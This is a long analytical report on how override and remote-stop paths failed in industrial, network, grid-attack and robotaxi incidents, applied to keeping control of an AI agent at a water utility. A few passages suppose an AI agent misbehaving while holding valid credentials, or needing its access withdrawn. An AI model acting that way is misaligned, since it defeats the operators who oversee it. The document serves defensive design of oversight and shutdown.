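In most of these cases the people in charge had to infer the most important fact from indirect signs. At Fukushima they judged whether the condenser was working by whether steam was coming out of it. The rig's crew had a panel that showed which commands had been sent, and neither airliner showed its pilots the angle at which the wings met the air. Boeing sold a display of this angle as an option, but neither airline had bought it. The mechanical pressure gauge at Fukushima is a good model because it measured pressure directly and needed no electricity, though people have to be able to reach such a gauge to read it. The water company could fit its valve with a pointer that moves with the shaft, and place it where a technician can read it through a window when the building is flooded.

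Most of the backups had never operated in the conditions in which people came to need them. None of the operators on shift at Fukushima had run the isolation condensers before that day. The trim wheel turns easily in a parked aircraft, and Boeing acknowledged after the second crash that its MAX simulators had not reproduced how stiff the wheel could become. The blind shear ram is difficult to test under realistic conditions because cutting pipe can damage its blades. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew had also used pipe thicker than the ram could reliably cut, according to its maker. A supervisor knew this, and Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with a second, stronger set of blades and then close the ram. But the deadman could not carry out that two-step sequence, so the workaround was available only in emergencies in which the crew still had control.

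Several procedures also relied on power. The vents at Fukushima needed a live control panel, the rig's disconnect needed its cables and hydraulic supply, and the MAX instructions worked best if the pilots used the electric motor before they switched it off. The pilots of Air France 447 had full power and a suitable procedure, but the procedure depended on somebody recognizing the fault in the first few seconds. A backup battery would not have helped them, though it would have helped at Fukushima.

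### Counting the times an override worked

Accident reports are the best evidence of how an override path fails. Few engineers would have included in a fault tree a miswired valve that worked only because a battery was dead. But like the list of drone crashes, the reports can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The cut-out switches on the 737 MAX worked at least once. On October 28, 2018, the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they used the switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. We know the details because the aircraft crashed on its next flight. The known uses of the switches against MCAS include one success and one failure, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 to 99 percent.

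After the Air France 447 crash, French investigators studied thirteen other flights that had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way, and every crew had kept control. Counting the crash, one crew in 14 lost control, or 7 percent, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 34 percent. The true figure is probably toward the low end, because the investigators could study only flights with good data, and crews may not have reported brief losses that caused no trouble. The sudden handover was dangerous, but most crews who faced it coped.

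The Chemical Safety Board found one earlier success for the shear ram. During an emergency disconnect in June 2003, it cut the thicker size of pipe, which it was not expected to cut reliably. The board points out that one success doesn't establish reliability. Under a Norwegian industry guideline, a preventer should fail less than once in 100 attempts to seal around a pipe or close an empty well, but the guideline sets no figure for cutting a pipe and sealing the well in a single operation.

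Fukushima's other reactors offer a rough comparison with Unit 1. Unit 2 also lost its control power, but its operators had just started a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. The pump's valves stayed open, and it kept cooling the reactor for nearly three days with nobody controlling it. At Unit 6, one diesel generator survived and kept Units 5 and 6 cool. The effects of the same flood depended on which valves were open when the power failed and where a generator happened to stand, so a report on Unit 1 alone would overstate the flood's role.

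The water company can collect the missing figures for its own stations by logging every remote stop, including those that work. If each of its thirteen stations had one stop a week, there would be 676 a year. After a year without a failure, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one stop in 225 fails. Because nearly all of those stops would happen on ordinary nights, the log should also record whether the station had mains power, a good link and a working level sensor each time.

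## Network failures and attacks that locked operators out

Every remote stop in the water company's log would travel over a mobile network that someone else runs. Network operators need an override path too, and it often passes through the network they are trying to fix. Facebook in 2021 and Rogers in 2022 lost most of the tools they needed to correct a mistake. Google kept its tools in 2025 but took forty minutes to apply an off switch. In Ukraine and Poland, attackers broke the operators' override path.

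### One maintenance command at Facebook

Facebook, now Meta, links its data centers through a private fiber-optic backbone. On October 4, 2021, at about 15:40 universal time, staff doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the backbone's capacity. According to the company, the command instead disconnected all the data centers, and a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking it. Facebook had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool.

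An automatic protection then made things worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate "facebook.com" into a numerical address, are at smaller sites around the world. Each site advertises a route to itself so that other networks can find it, and withdraws the route if it loses contact with the data centers. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because traffic goes to a healthy site instead. On October 4 every site lost contact at once, and they all withdrew their routes. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says it looked from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centers at once. The designers had made the same kind of mistake as the designers of the condenser valves at Fukushima, which followed a rule that suited a broken pipe but not a blackout.

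The engineers couldn't log in to the data centers in the normal way, and their out-of-band access was also down. Many of the tools they used to investigate faults needed the name servers. Facebook didn't explain why the out-of-band access had failed, and one NANOG member asked whether it had depended on the name servers too.

Facebook then had to send engineers to its data centers. The buildings were hard to enter and the routers hard to alter even with physical access, and these precautions against intruders delayed the repair. Facebook had rehearsed losing a data center or a whole region, but never the backbone. The name servers became reachable again at about 21:20, more than five and a half hours after the command, and ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* puts the whole outage at more than seven hours.

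### Rogers loses its own phones

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, ran its mobile and fixed-line services over one core network. Early on July 8, 2022, staff upgrading that network deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The times below come from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator.

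| Time since the change | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (4:43 a.m.) | Staff delete the filter |
| 15 minutes | Routing information overwhelms the core routers, which stop carrying traffic |
| About 2 hours | Staff reach the network operations center |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers warns the companies that run the emergency-call network |
| About 5 hours | Rogers sends other carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites |
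| About 14 hours | Engineers find the cause |
| 15 hours 49 minutes | Some customers get service back |
| 26 hours 17 minutes | The outage ends |

More than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers' engineers also lost the management network they used to reach equipment for repairs, because it ran over the core that had failed. The operations center had no line from another carrier. Most staff relied on Rogers for their phones and home internet, so managers struggled to assemble a team.

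Without the management network, the engineers couldn't read the failed routers' error logs. They had made several changes that night and didn't know which to reverse. At first they focused on the core routers, although the fault was in the distribution routers that fed them. At 6 a.m. the chief technology officer warned his counterparts at two competitors about possible cyberattacks.

The deletion happened in the sixth of the upgrade's seven stages. Rogers had rated the project as high risk, but its scoring formula lowered the risk score for earlier successes, so by then the change counted as low risk and did not require laboratory testing. Five successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if all the stages had been alike, that record would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 percent.

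Many routers can automatically restore their old settings unless an engineer confirms a new configuration within a set time, so an engineer who has locked herself out only has to wait. Rogers hadn't set this up, and Xona Partners thinks it's unclear whether it would have helped. This feature works only if the trouble appears before the engineer confirms the change.

The failure was also only partial, which made emergency calls harder. When a phone loses its own carrier's signal, it can place an emergency call through another carrier. But Rogers' masts kept transmitting while its core network was down, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete the call. Some newer phones switched carriers anyway. Callers whose phones didn't switch would probably have been better off if the masts had stopped transmitting too.

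Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency staff phones that use other carriers. In a July 2026 letter in the regulator's file on the outage (CRTC, *General Information*), Rogers says it has carried out all of Xona Partners' recommendations. A drill that shuts down the core network would test whether the new management network is separate from it.

### Google's red button

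On May 29, 2025, Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, began adding code that checked customers' requests against a new kind of quota policy. It introduced the code one region at a time as a precaution, but no region yet had a policy that would make the faulty part run, so the gradual rollout couldn't reveal the fault. The code also lacked error handling and a flag to keep it switched off at first, according to Google's incident report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

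At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten, according to the copy of the report that Ventrata, a booking-software company, posted for its customers. The new code had a "red button" that turned off that part of the checks. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes into the incident and that the rollout was complete within 40. The faulty policy had reached every region in seconds, but turning off the checks took twice as long as the pumping station's reservoir takes to overflow.

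Service took time to return after the stop took effect. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces Google's first summary, in which all regions but one had recovered by 12:48. In the remaining region, the central United States, restarting programs overloaded the policy database, and the disruption lasted until 13:49. This last delay, R in the formula for stopping the pumps, was longer than all the earlier steps combined.

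Customers had trouble finding out what was happening. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a log of Google's public updates, shows the first update at 11:46, about an hour after the crashes began. According to Google's report, the outage had also taken down the system behind its status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

Google's engineers found the cause of their outage in ten minutes, while Rogers' engineers took fourteen hours. The faults differed, but much of the difference in time must come from what each team could still see. Like the list of drone crashes, these cases can't be used to estimate how often backup access fails.

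Afterwards Google said it would redesign the checks to *fail open*, meaning that requests go through when a check breaks. This will keep customers online during the next similar fault. But failing open, like keeping old settings, would be the wrong default for withdrawing an AI agent's permission.

### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine saw the cursors on their screens move without their input and open circuit breakers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial control systems, reports that the attackers had disabled the operators' keyboards and mice, so they could only watch. The attackers had stolen valid logins and used remote-control software the companies had installed themselves. They hit three companies within half an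 hour and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

The attackers had also prepared to obstruct the repair. Backup batteries for computers can often be scheduled over the network to shut down for maintenance. At one company the attackers used this feature to cut power to the internal telephone server, and the control room lost contact with its regional offices and substations. At another they scheduled the main data center to lose power several hours later. When the computers there restarted, a disk-erasing program the attackers had planted took full effect.

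The worst damage was to the converters that pass commands from the companies' networks to substation equipment. The attackers overwrote the converters' built-in software, and even the manufacturer couldn't repair them. Operators who got their workstations back still couldn't use them to close breakers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing center, calls the destruction of the converters "blowing the bridges".

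Meanwhile, thousands of automated calls blocked a company's customer phone line. ICS-CERT believes this also disrupted the company's coordination, while SANS and E-ISAC think the attackers mainly wanted to frustrate customers.

The operators took their control systems offline, which shut the attackers out but also gave up whatever remote control the companies had left. Crews drove to the substations and worked the breakers by hand. They restored power in about six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), and in three hours at the company serving the area around Kyiv. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations manually.

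ICS-CERT notes that the companies had no plan for such an attack and recovered quickly because their staff were used to manual operation. It warns that American utilities rely more on automation. The US team based its account on interviews at six organizations and couldn't examine the technical evidence independently, but the interviews and documents were consistent. Its main advice is to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation" of the plant. The same plan would work equally well for an AI agent that misbehaves while holding a valid login, since the operator would again see legitimate-looking commands she hadn't given.

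### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers damaged equipment at the substations that connect at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms to the grid. The farms kept generating power, but the grid companies could no longer communicate with them or control them. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, the attackers got in through firewalls that required only a password and found many devices still using their factory passwords.

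A controller called a remote terminal unit carries out the grid company's commands at such a substation. On most of these controllers, the attackers installed corrupted software that caused endless restarts, and on others they deleted all the files. They also reset the devices that translate between network and serial signals, changed the passwords, and gave each device an unreachable network address. These substations have a main link and a backup link to the grid company, but a backup link doesn't help when the controller is broken.

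Parts of the attack ran automatically, working through the devices in order of network address. If it failed on one device, it skipped the remaining devices in that part of the network, so changing a single password could have protected them.

CERT Polska says that the attack didn't threaten the stability of the grid, and that losing the output of all 30 farms wouldn't have either. But grid companies sometimes need to cut a farm's output, for example when a line is overloaded. A farm that keeps generating after it loses contact is then a bigger problem than one that shuts down, and nobody could have told these farms to stop.

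The attackers also reached a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, as CERT Polska revealed in August 2026 in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. They got in through an extra link kept for reliability. One of the wind farms had a mobile router for communicating with the grid company over a private mobile network. The attackers scanned this network from the router and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. The grid company had set up the network so that any device on it could contact any other, which is common in Poland.

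At about 7 a.m. the attackers switched several of the plant's controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The stop stayed in force until reset, as an emergency stop should, but only the attackers had the password to reset it. At about 7:30, with the attackers still in the network, the plant's staff began getting around the lock by returning the controllers to their factory settings and loading saved copies of the programs. No customer lost heat.

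Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the company first assumed they had made a mistake. Resetting the controllers also erased the logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. If the water company's agent misbehaved, wiping the computer could get the pumps running sooner, but it could also destroy the record of what went wrong unless the company kept a copy elsewhere.

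### Where nobody is on site

People on site ended the outages at Facebook, Rogers, the Ukrainian substations and the Polish heat plant. Google was the exception, because its engineers could still work remotely. The substations at the Polish wind and solar farms are normally unstaffed, so nobody was there to switch anything by hand.

Network failures are harder to handle on boats without a crew. Reuters reported in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) that a worldwide failure of Starlink's satellite internet in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off the California coast for almost an hour. The boats look like speedboats without seats, so sending someone to drive one home may not be practical. Drifting did little harm in a test in open water, but a one-knot current carries a boat nearly two kilometers in an hour, which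 could put it on rocks or in a shipping lane.

The Navy had an earlier warning in April 2025, when the Starlink connection struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. A Navy safety report blamed Starlink's limits under that load, along with problems in another supplier's radios and a third company's network system. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that a cheap service available everywhere is worth the risk of an outage. That is reasonable if the boats can operate safely on their own for an hour. A second link over another company's satellites would help in an outage like August's, but both links would still need the boat's own power and computer.

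On land, people can still run an unstaffed site by hand as a last resort, if they get there in time. Suppose an attack like the Polish one stops the pumps at all thirteen of the water company's stations and cuts them off from the control room. Each reservoir holds enough water for eight hours. If a crew needs 90 minutes per station, including the drive, one crew can restart five stations before the water runs out. Two crews would leave three towns without water, so the company would need three crews to reach every station in time.

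With no readings in the control room, the crews would then have to watch each reservoir and switch the pumps themselves. Keeping one person at each of the 13 stations around the clock would take 13 × 168 = 2,184 hours a week, or about 55 people working 40 hours each. The company now covers the night with one operator. The Ukrainian companies had to work by hand for more than two months.

The simple level controller that takes over when the agent's lease expires would greatly reduce that number, but it should have no network connection. At two of the Polish sites, attackers deleted files from the protection relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect the equipment, and the relays shut down. A float in the reservoir, wired directly to the contactors, isn't vulnerable to this kind of attack because it has no files or passwords.

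The crews also need a way to work the pumps by hand that bypasses the agent's computer, and copies of the controllers' programs that they can carry. They should have metal keys too, because an electronic lock that checks badges over the network could keep them outside.

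## Robotaxis cut off from their human helpers

The water company can restart its thirteen stations by sending out crews with keys, but a robotaxi company has hundreds of cars moving around a city and a much smaller remote staff to help those that can't handle a situation on their own. In San Francisco in December 2025, a blackout caused so many help requests at once that Waymo's staff fell behind. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's cars stopped together, probably because they had lost contact with the company's computers. Stopping was the cautious response for each car, but in both cities the stopped cars blocked roads.

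### How a driverless car asks for help

A robotaxi steers and brakes with its own computers. When its software can't reliably determine how to proceed, it sends a request to remote assistance staff. As Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains, the person who answers sends back a signal about the safest action without taking control, and the car then usually goes ahead. California law distinguishes this job from that of a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. A remote driver needs a fast, steady link, as the simulator experiments showed, whereas advice can arrive a few seconds late without doing harm.

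Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in the order they arrive. At some dark junctions, the car also requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, the car then stays stopped until somebody replies. A five-second wait causes little disruption, but a car that waits ten minutes at a junction obstructs traffic.

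A car that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of vehicle automation, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. At level 4, the level robotaxi companies claim, the car must be able to reach it without human help. The definition sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be, so a car could meet it by pulling into a parking space or by stopping in the middle lane.

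The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add such a minimum. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, meaning it still needs a person to take over when it gets into trouble.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had trouble with lost connections several years earlier. On the night of June 28, 2022, nearly 60 of its cars in San Francisco lost contact with a company server over about 90 minutes and stopped, some of them in crosswalks. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach district, and the company blamed a music festival across the city for overloading the mobile network.

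Two months later, a Cruise car harmed a pedestrian by moving when it should have stayed still. It hit her after another car had knocked her into its path, stopped, and then tried to pull over. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

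### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The table combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights |
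| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers begin calling its hotline for emergency crews |
| About 5:00 | The cars' requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
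| 5:28 | City staff first call Waymo about that car |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about a Waymo car blocking the street near that fire |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later. But from about 5 p.m., the remote staff took longer than usual to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions.

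Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to fetch the rest, including some cars that had parked out of the way. The company cautions that dark traffic signals did not cause every stop. The count also includes stops caused by congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary delays such as a crowded merge. It adds that nobody can be sure a car needed the help it received without an expert review of each stop.

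These are fair caveats. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four such signals for each stop. But 1,593 stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours of standing still, and the true total could be several times that. Waymo has not made it public. At a regulators' conference on January 9, the company declined to give any figures, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the numbers above three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it has for each remote worker, as SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports. (SFCTA also speaks of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. The cars numbered 829.)

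The city, counting differently, found 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted multiple calls about the same incident once and left out complaints that gave no location. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, one of which ran 41 minutes late. The city thinks its records greatly understate the trouble because its staff were busy with the emergency.

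The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency line was receiving about 40 percent more calls than on an average day. The hotline had already been slow in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The mayor had to step in again in December by calling the company's chief executive.

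Waymo and the city also disagree about how many cars emergency crews had to move. Waymo knows of two, and the city documented at least four incidents. The city's figure is more likely to be right, since its own crews did the work and Waymo says it cannot speak for them. The total number of cars that had to be retrieved, whether by emergency crews or anyone else, could be as high as 64, which the city calculated from Waymo's percentage. SFCTA puts that total at no less than 63.

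Waymo also says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. That may be true of the signals, but by 3 p.m. firefighters had already moved one car and dispatchers were calling about others. The city saw the first signs of trouble about two hours before the surge Waymo describes.

### Were the cars out of contact?

Axios reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks, and experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog of requests instead. The known facts fit Waymo's explanation better. The company saw requests rise, so many of them must have arrived, and nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on. The hotline was slow too, and the city's calls to it don't depend on a car's mobile link. But nobody has published measurements of the cars' connections that evening, and patchy coverage could have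 made the backlog worse.

Smith also suggests that the staff may have replied with advice that the cars' software would not accept, or that the system that sorts and assigns requests may have handled the surge badly. He notes that photographs show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering requests in the order they arrive works poorly, because the car at the back cannot move until someone helps the car at the front.

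The right remedy depends on why a robotaxi can't get help. Extra staff shorten a backlog of requests but can't reach a car that has lost its signal. A second mobile network can reconnect that car, though it won't shorten the backlog.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Some had stopped on elevated roads, and other drivers rear-ended several, but nobody was injured.

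*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. He called customer service repeatedly but got no answer, and after about half an hour an automated voice in the car cited a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The journey should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

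Another passenger pressed the car's SOS button and within seconds reached a person who told him there was a network fault and let him out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The system kept cutting off a different passenger's SOS calls, and he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in August. The help lines may have worked for only some people because many passengers were calling a small staff at once.

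According to Lu, his car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded. So at least one of the stopped cars could evidently still drive, and could have left the traffic lane earlier if its software had allowed it.

The police attributed the event to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary column, states the communication break as fact and adds that it triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. This account is plausible and agrees with what staff told passengers, but it is not an official finding. By early September, Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes.

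Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide, which kept every robotaxi company from adding cars, starting new tests or expanding to more cities, according to Gioino, who cites Bloomberg. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorizations took effect again in July. In August, Baidu's cars returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan. Because one company's fault held up the whole industry for months, Baidu's competitors also have reason to want its findings published.

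### Why stopping became the hazard

A single robotaxi that stops when it is unsure does little harm on most streets, because drivers go around it and a remote helper soon answers its request for help. This approach depends on stops being rare and short, which they aren't during a blackout or a lost connection.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ambulance passes 20 junctions on its way to a patient. On a normal evening, stalled cars block one junction in 1,000, so an ambulance meets a blocked junction on about 2 percent of trips. During a blackout, they block one in 50, and the share rises to 33 percent. If the blackout also raises the number of ambulance trips that evening from 100 to 140, the number delayed goes from two to about 46. No test of a single car would reveal the problem, because each car behaves the same way on both evenings.

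The definition of a minimal risk condition has the same gap. It concerns the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue, and a stationary car with its hazard lights on may well have a low risk of crashing. It leaves out the harm to the patient waiting for the ambulance. A better definition would include the harm a stopped car does to other people, and would cover the case where every car in the fleet stops for the same reason.

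A car that has only lost its link could instead keep driving to a shoulder, a side street or the next exit, and stop there. Its sensors and driving software still work, and no human was steering before the link failed. Reaching an exit 2 km away takes three minutes at 40 km/h. A hundred cars would need about 700 meters of curb, so the company would have to plan in advance how to spread them out, for example by giving each car a list of stopping places it can use without a connection.

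The strongest argument against making this a general rule is the incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The car's software had misclassified what happened, and the car would have done less harm by staying where it was. The right response depends on why the car is stopping. After a collision, or when its sensors disagree, a car should stay put until a person has checked. A lost link is no evidence that the car is perceiving the road incorrectly. Engineers can separate the two cases, though a single event such as an earthquake could cause both at once.

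### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars send fewer requests for human help. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their confirmation requests about dark traffic signals. An internal alert also warns the company when these requests suddenly increase. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution early in its operations, and that they worked during smaller outages.

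Success in smaller outages was weak evidence that the service could handle a larger one, because delays stay short until requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, as in the earlier example of 1,200 cars and 40 staff. Halving the requests in that example would end the backlog, which would otherwise take more than 20 extra staff.

The drawback is that cars will enter some junctions without a check that their designers once thought necessary. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often staff tell a car to wait. Suppose the cars ask staff at one in five of 7,000 dark junctions, which makes 1,400 requests. If staff hold a car back once in 200 requests, they prevent seven risky crossings during the blackout, so the check is worth keeping. If they do so once in 10,000 requests, they prevent about one risky crossing in every seven such blackouts, and the check does more harm than good.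 Waymo should be able to work out the real rate from its records, and a regulator could ask for it.

The remedy also has two gaps. First, somebody has to mark the blackout and the message has to reach the cars, so the remedy may fail if the mobile network has already gone down. A car could avoid this by counting dark traffic lights itself and treating the third in a row as a blackout. Second, the remedy covers little besides dark traffic lights. Smoke, floodwater or fallen masonry would prompt different questions, and requests for human help could surge again.

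### More staff, drills and manual release

A company can also employ more people. SB 1246, California senator Dave Cortese's bill on driverless cars, at one stage required one remote worker for every three passenger cars. The California Legislature eased this to one for every five in May 2026, and the final law has no ratio. At one to five, 829 cars would need 166 people on duty at all times, or about 700 full-time employees. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation opposed the bill as a set of rigid mandates.

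Critics of fixed staffing ratios have a good case. A car that asks for help once a day needs far less staff than one that asks every ten minutes, but a fixed ratio requires the same staffing for both. A limit on how long a car may wait during a surge in requests would make more sense, with the company free to choose how to meet it. A company that serves several cities could borrow staff from the quiet ones, since a blackout in one city seldom affects the others. If the cars in Wuhan had lost their link to remote staff, neither a wait limit nor extra staff would have helped.

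Drills would show which of these problems a company has. San Francisco wants the state to require joint exercises that test each company's emergency plan in tabletop form and, where the city requests it, on the road. The plans would have to grow with the fleet. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had earlier called for planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. Waymo told the state that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking, and described what happened as a "novel challenge". But California often loses power, and the Cruise cars had shown what happens when a fleet stops together, though the scale may have been new to Waymo's fleet.

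To get a robotaxi out of the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. This procedure relies on the same link, and perhaps the same busy staff, as the company's other remote help. A release that works without the company's permission would be more dependable in a blackout, but it would also make the car easier to steal. Giving fire crews a physical key is one compromise.

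Even when manual release works perfectly, it takes emergency crews away from their other duties. If a crew needs ten minutes to move each car, moving 60 cars takes ten hours of crew time. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said at the March hearing that emergency crews were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relies on them too much. Manual release is worth having for a car that blocks an ambulance, but the company needs its own crews to move the rest.

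### New rules in California and China

California passed AB 1777, a law on emergency response, in 2024, but its requirements took effect only in July 2026, after the blackout. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) included them in a wider set of rules, which its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes. The governor signed SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the text. The last column of the table follows from the wording of the requirements.

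| Requirement for driverless fleets | In force | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds | July 2026 | Enough staff during a surge |
| Within two minutes of an official's message, direct cars to leave or avoid an area | July 2026 | A working link to the cars |
| Give police and firefighters access to the car's manual override, if it has one | July 2026 | A trained person at the car |
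| Secure enough communications capacity for the largest expected number of remote sessions | July 2028 | The company's own estimate of that number |
| Immediately send a technician to a car that is blocking traffic | July 2028 | A route through the traffic |
| Tell the city at once where the cars are when much of the fleet fails | July 2028 | Knowing where they are |

If the 30-second rule had been in force and Waymo had met it, dispatchers would have avoided most of their time on hold with the hotline. The rule would have helped the ambulance less, because 14 minutes passed between the ambulance's dispatch and the first call to Waymo, and somebody still had to move the car.

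SB 1246 adds fines of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. A company whose car blocks an ambulance for 29 minutes avoids that fine, but it can face a smaller one for failing to send the technician promptly. Companies will also have to give the DMV quarterly records of obstructions and of how quickly their technicians respond. The DMV will publish summaries, which could include some of the figures that Waymo has withheld.

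In July, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) that the bill defined a fleetwide failure so broadly that a fault in a few cars would require a notice, and that emergency officials could receive too many notices. Lawmakers narrowed the definition in the final version, which applies only when a substantial number of cars in one area stop or are likely to.

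Another weakness remains. Companies must have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, unless a wider telecommunications failure outside their control has cut the car's mobile connection. It's reasonable not to punish a company for a dead mast. But an earthquake could easily cause such a failure, and the exemption leaves open what the cars should do in the meantime. For commercial cars without a steering wheel and pedals, the law requires that remote staff be able to put the car in neutral so that emergency crews can push it. In the same earthquake, this would fail along with the link, and the company would have to send a technician or a tow truck through the damaged streets. (The exemption would probably not cover a fault in a company's own servers, which may be what happened in Wuhan.)

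China is taking a different approach by setting requirements for the car itself. According to Ifeng's column, the final draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a self-driving system to respond reasonably with its own onboard equipment, without relying on remote staff, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This addresses the underlying cause of what seems to have happened in Wuhan, but it will change nothing if stopping in the lane counts as a reasonable response.

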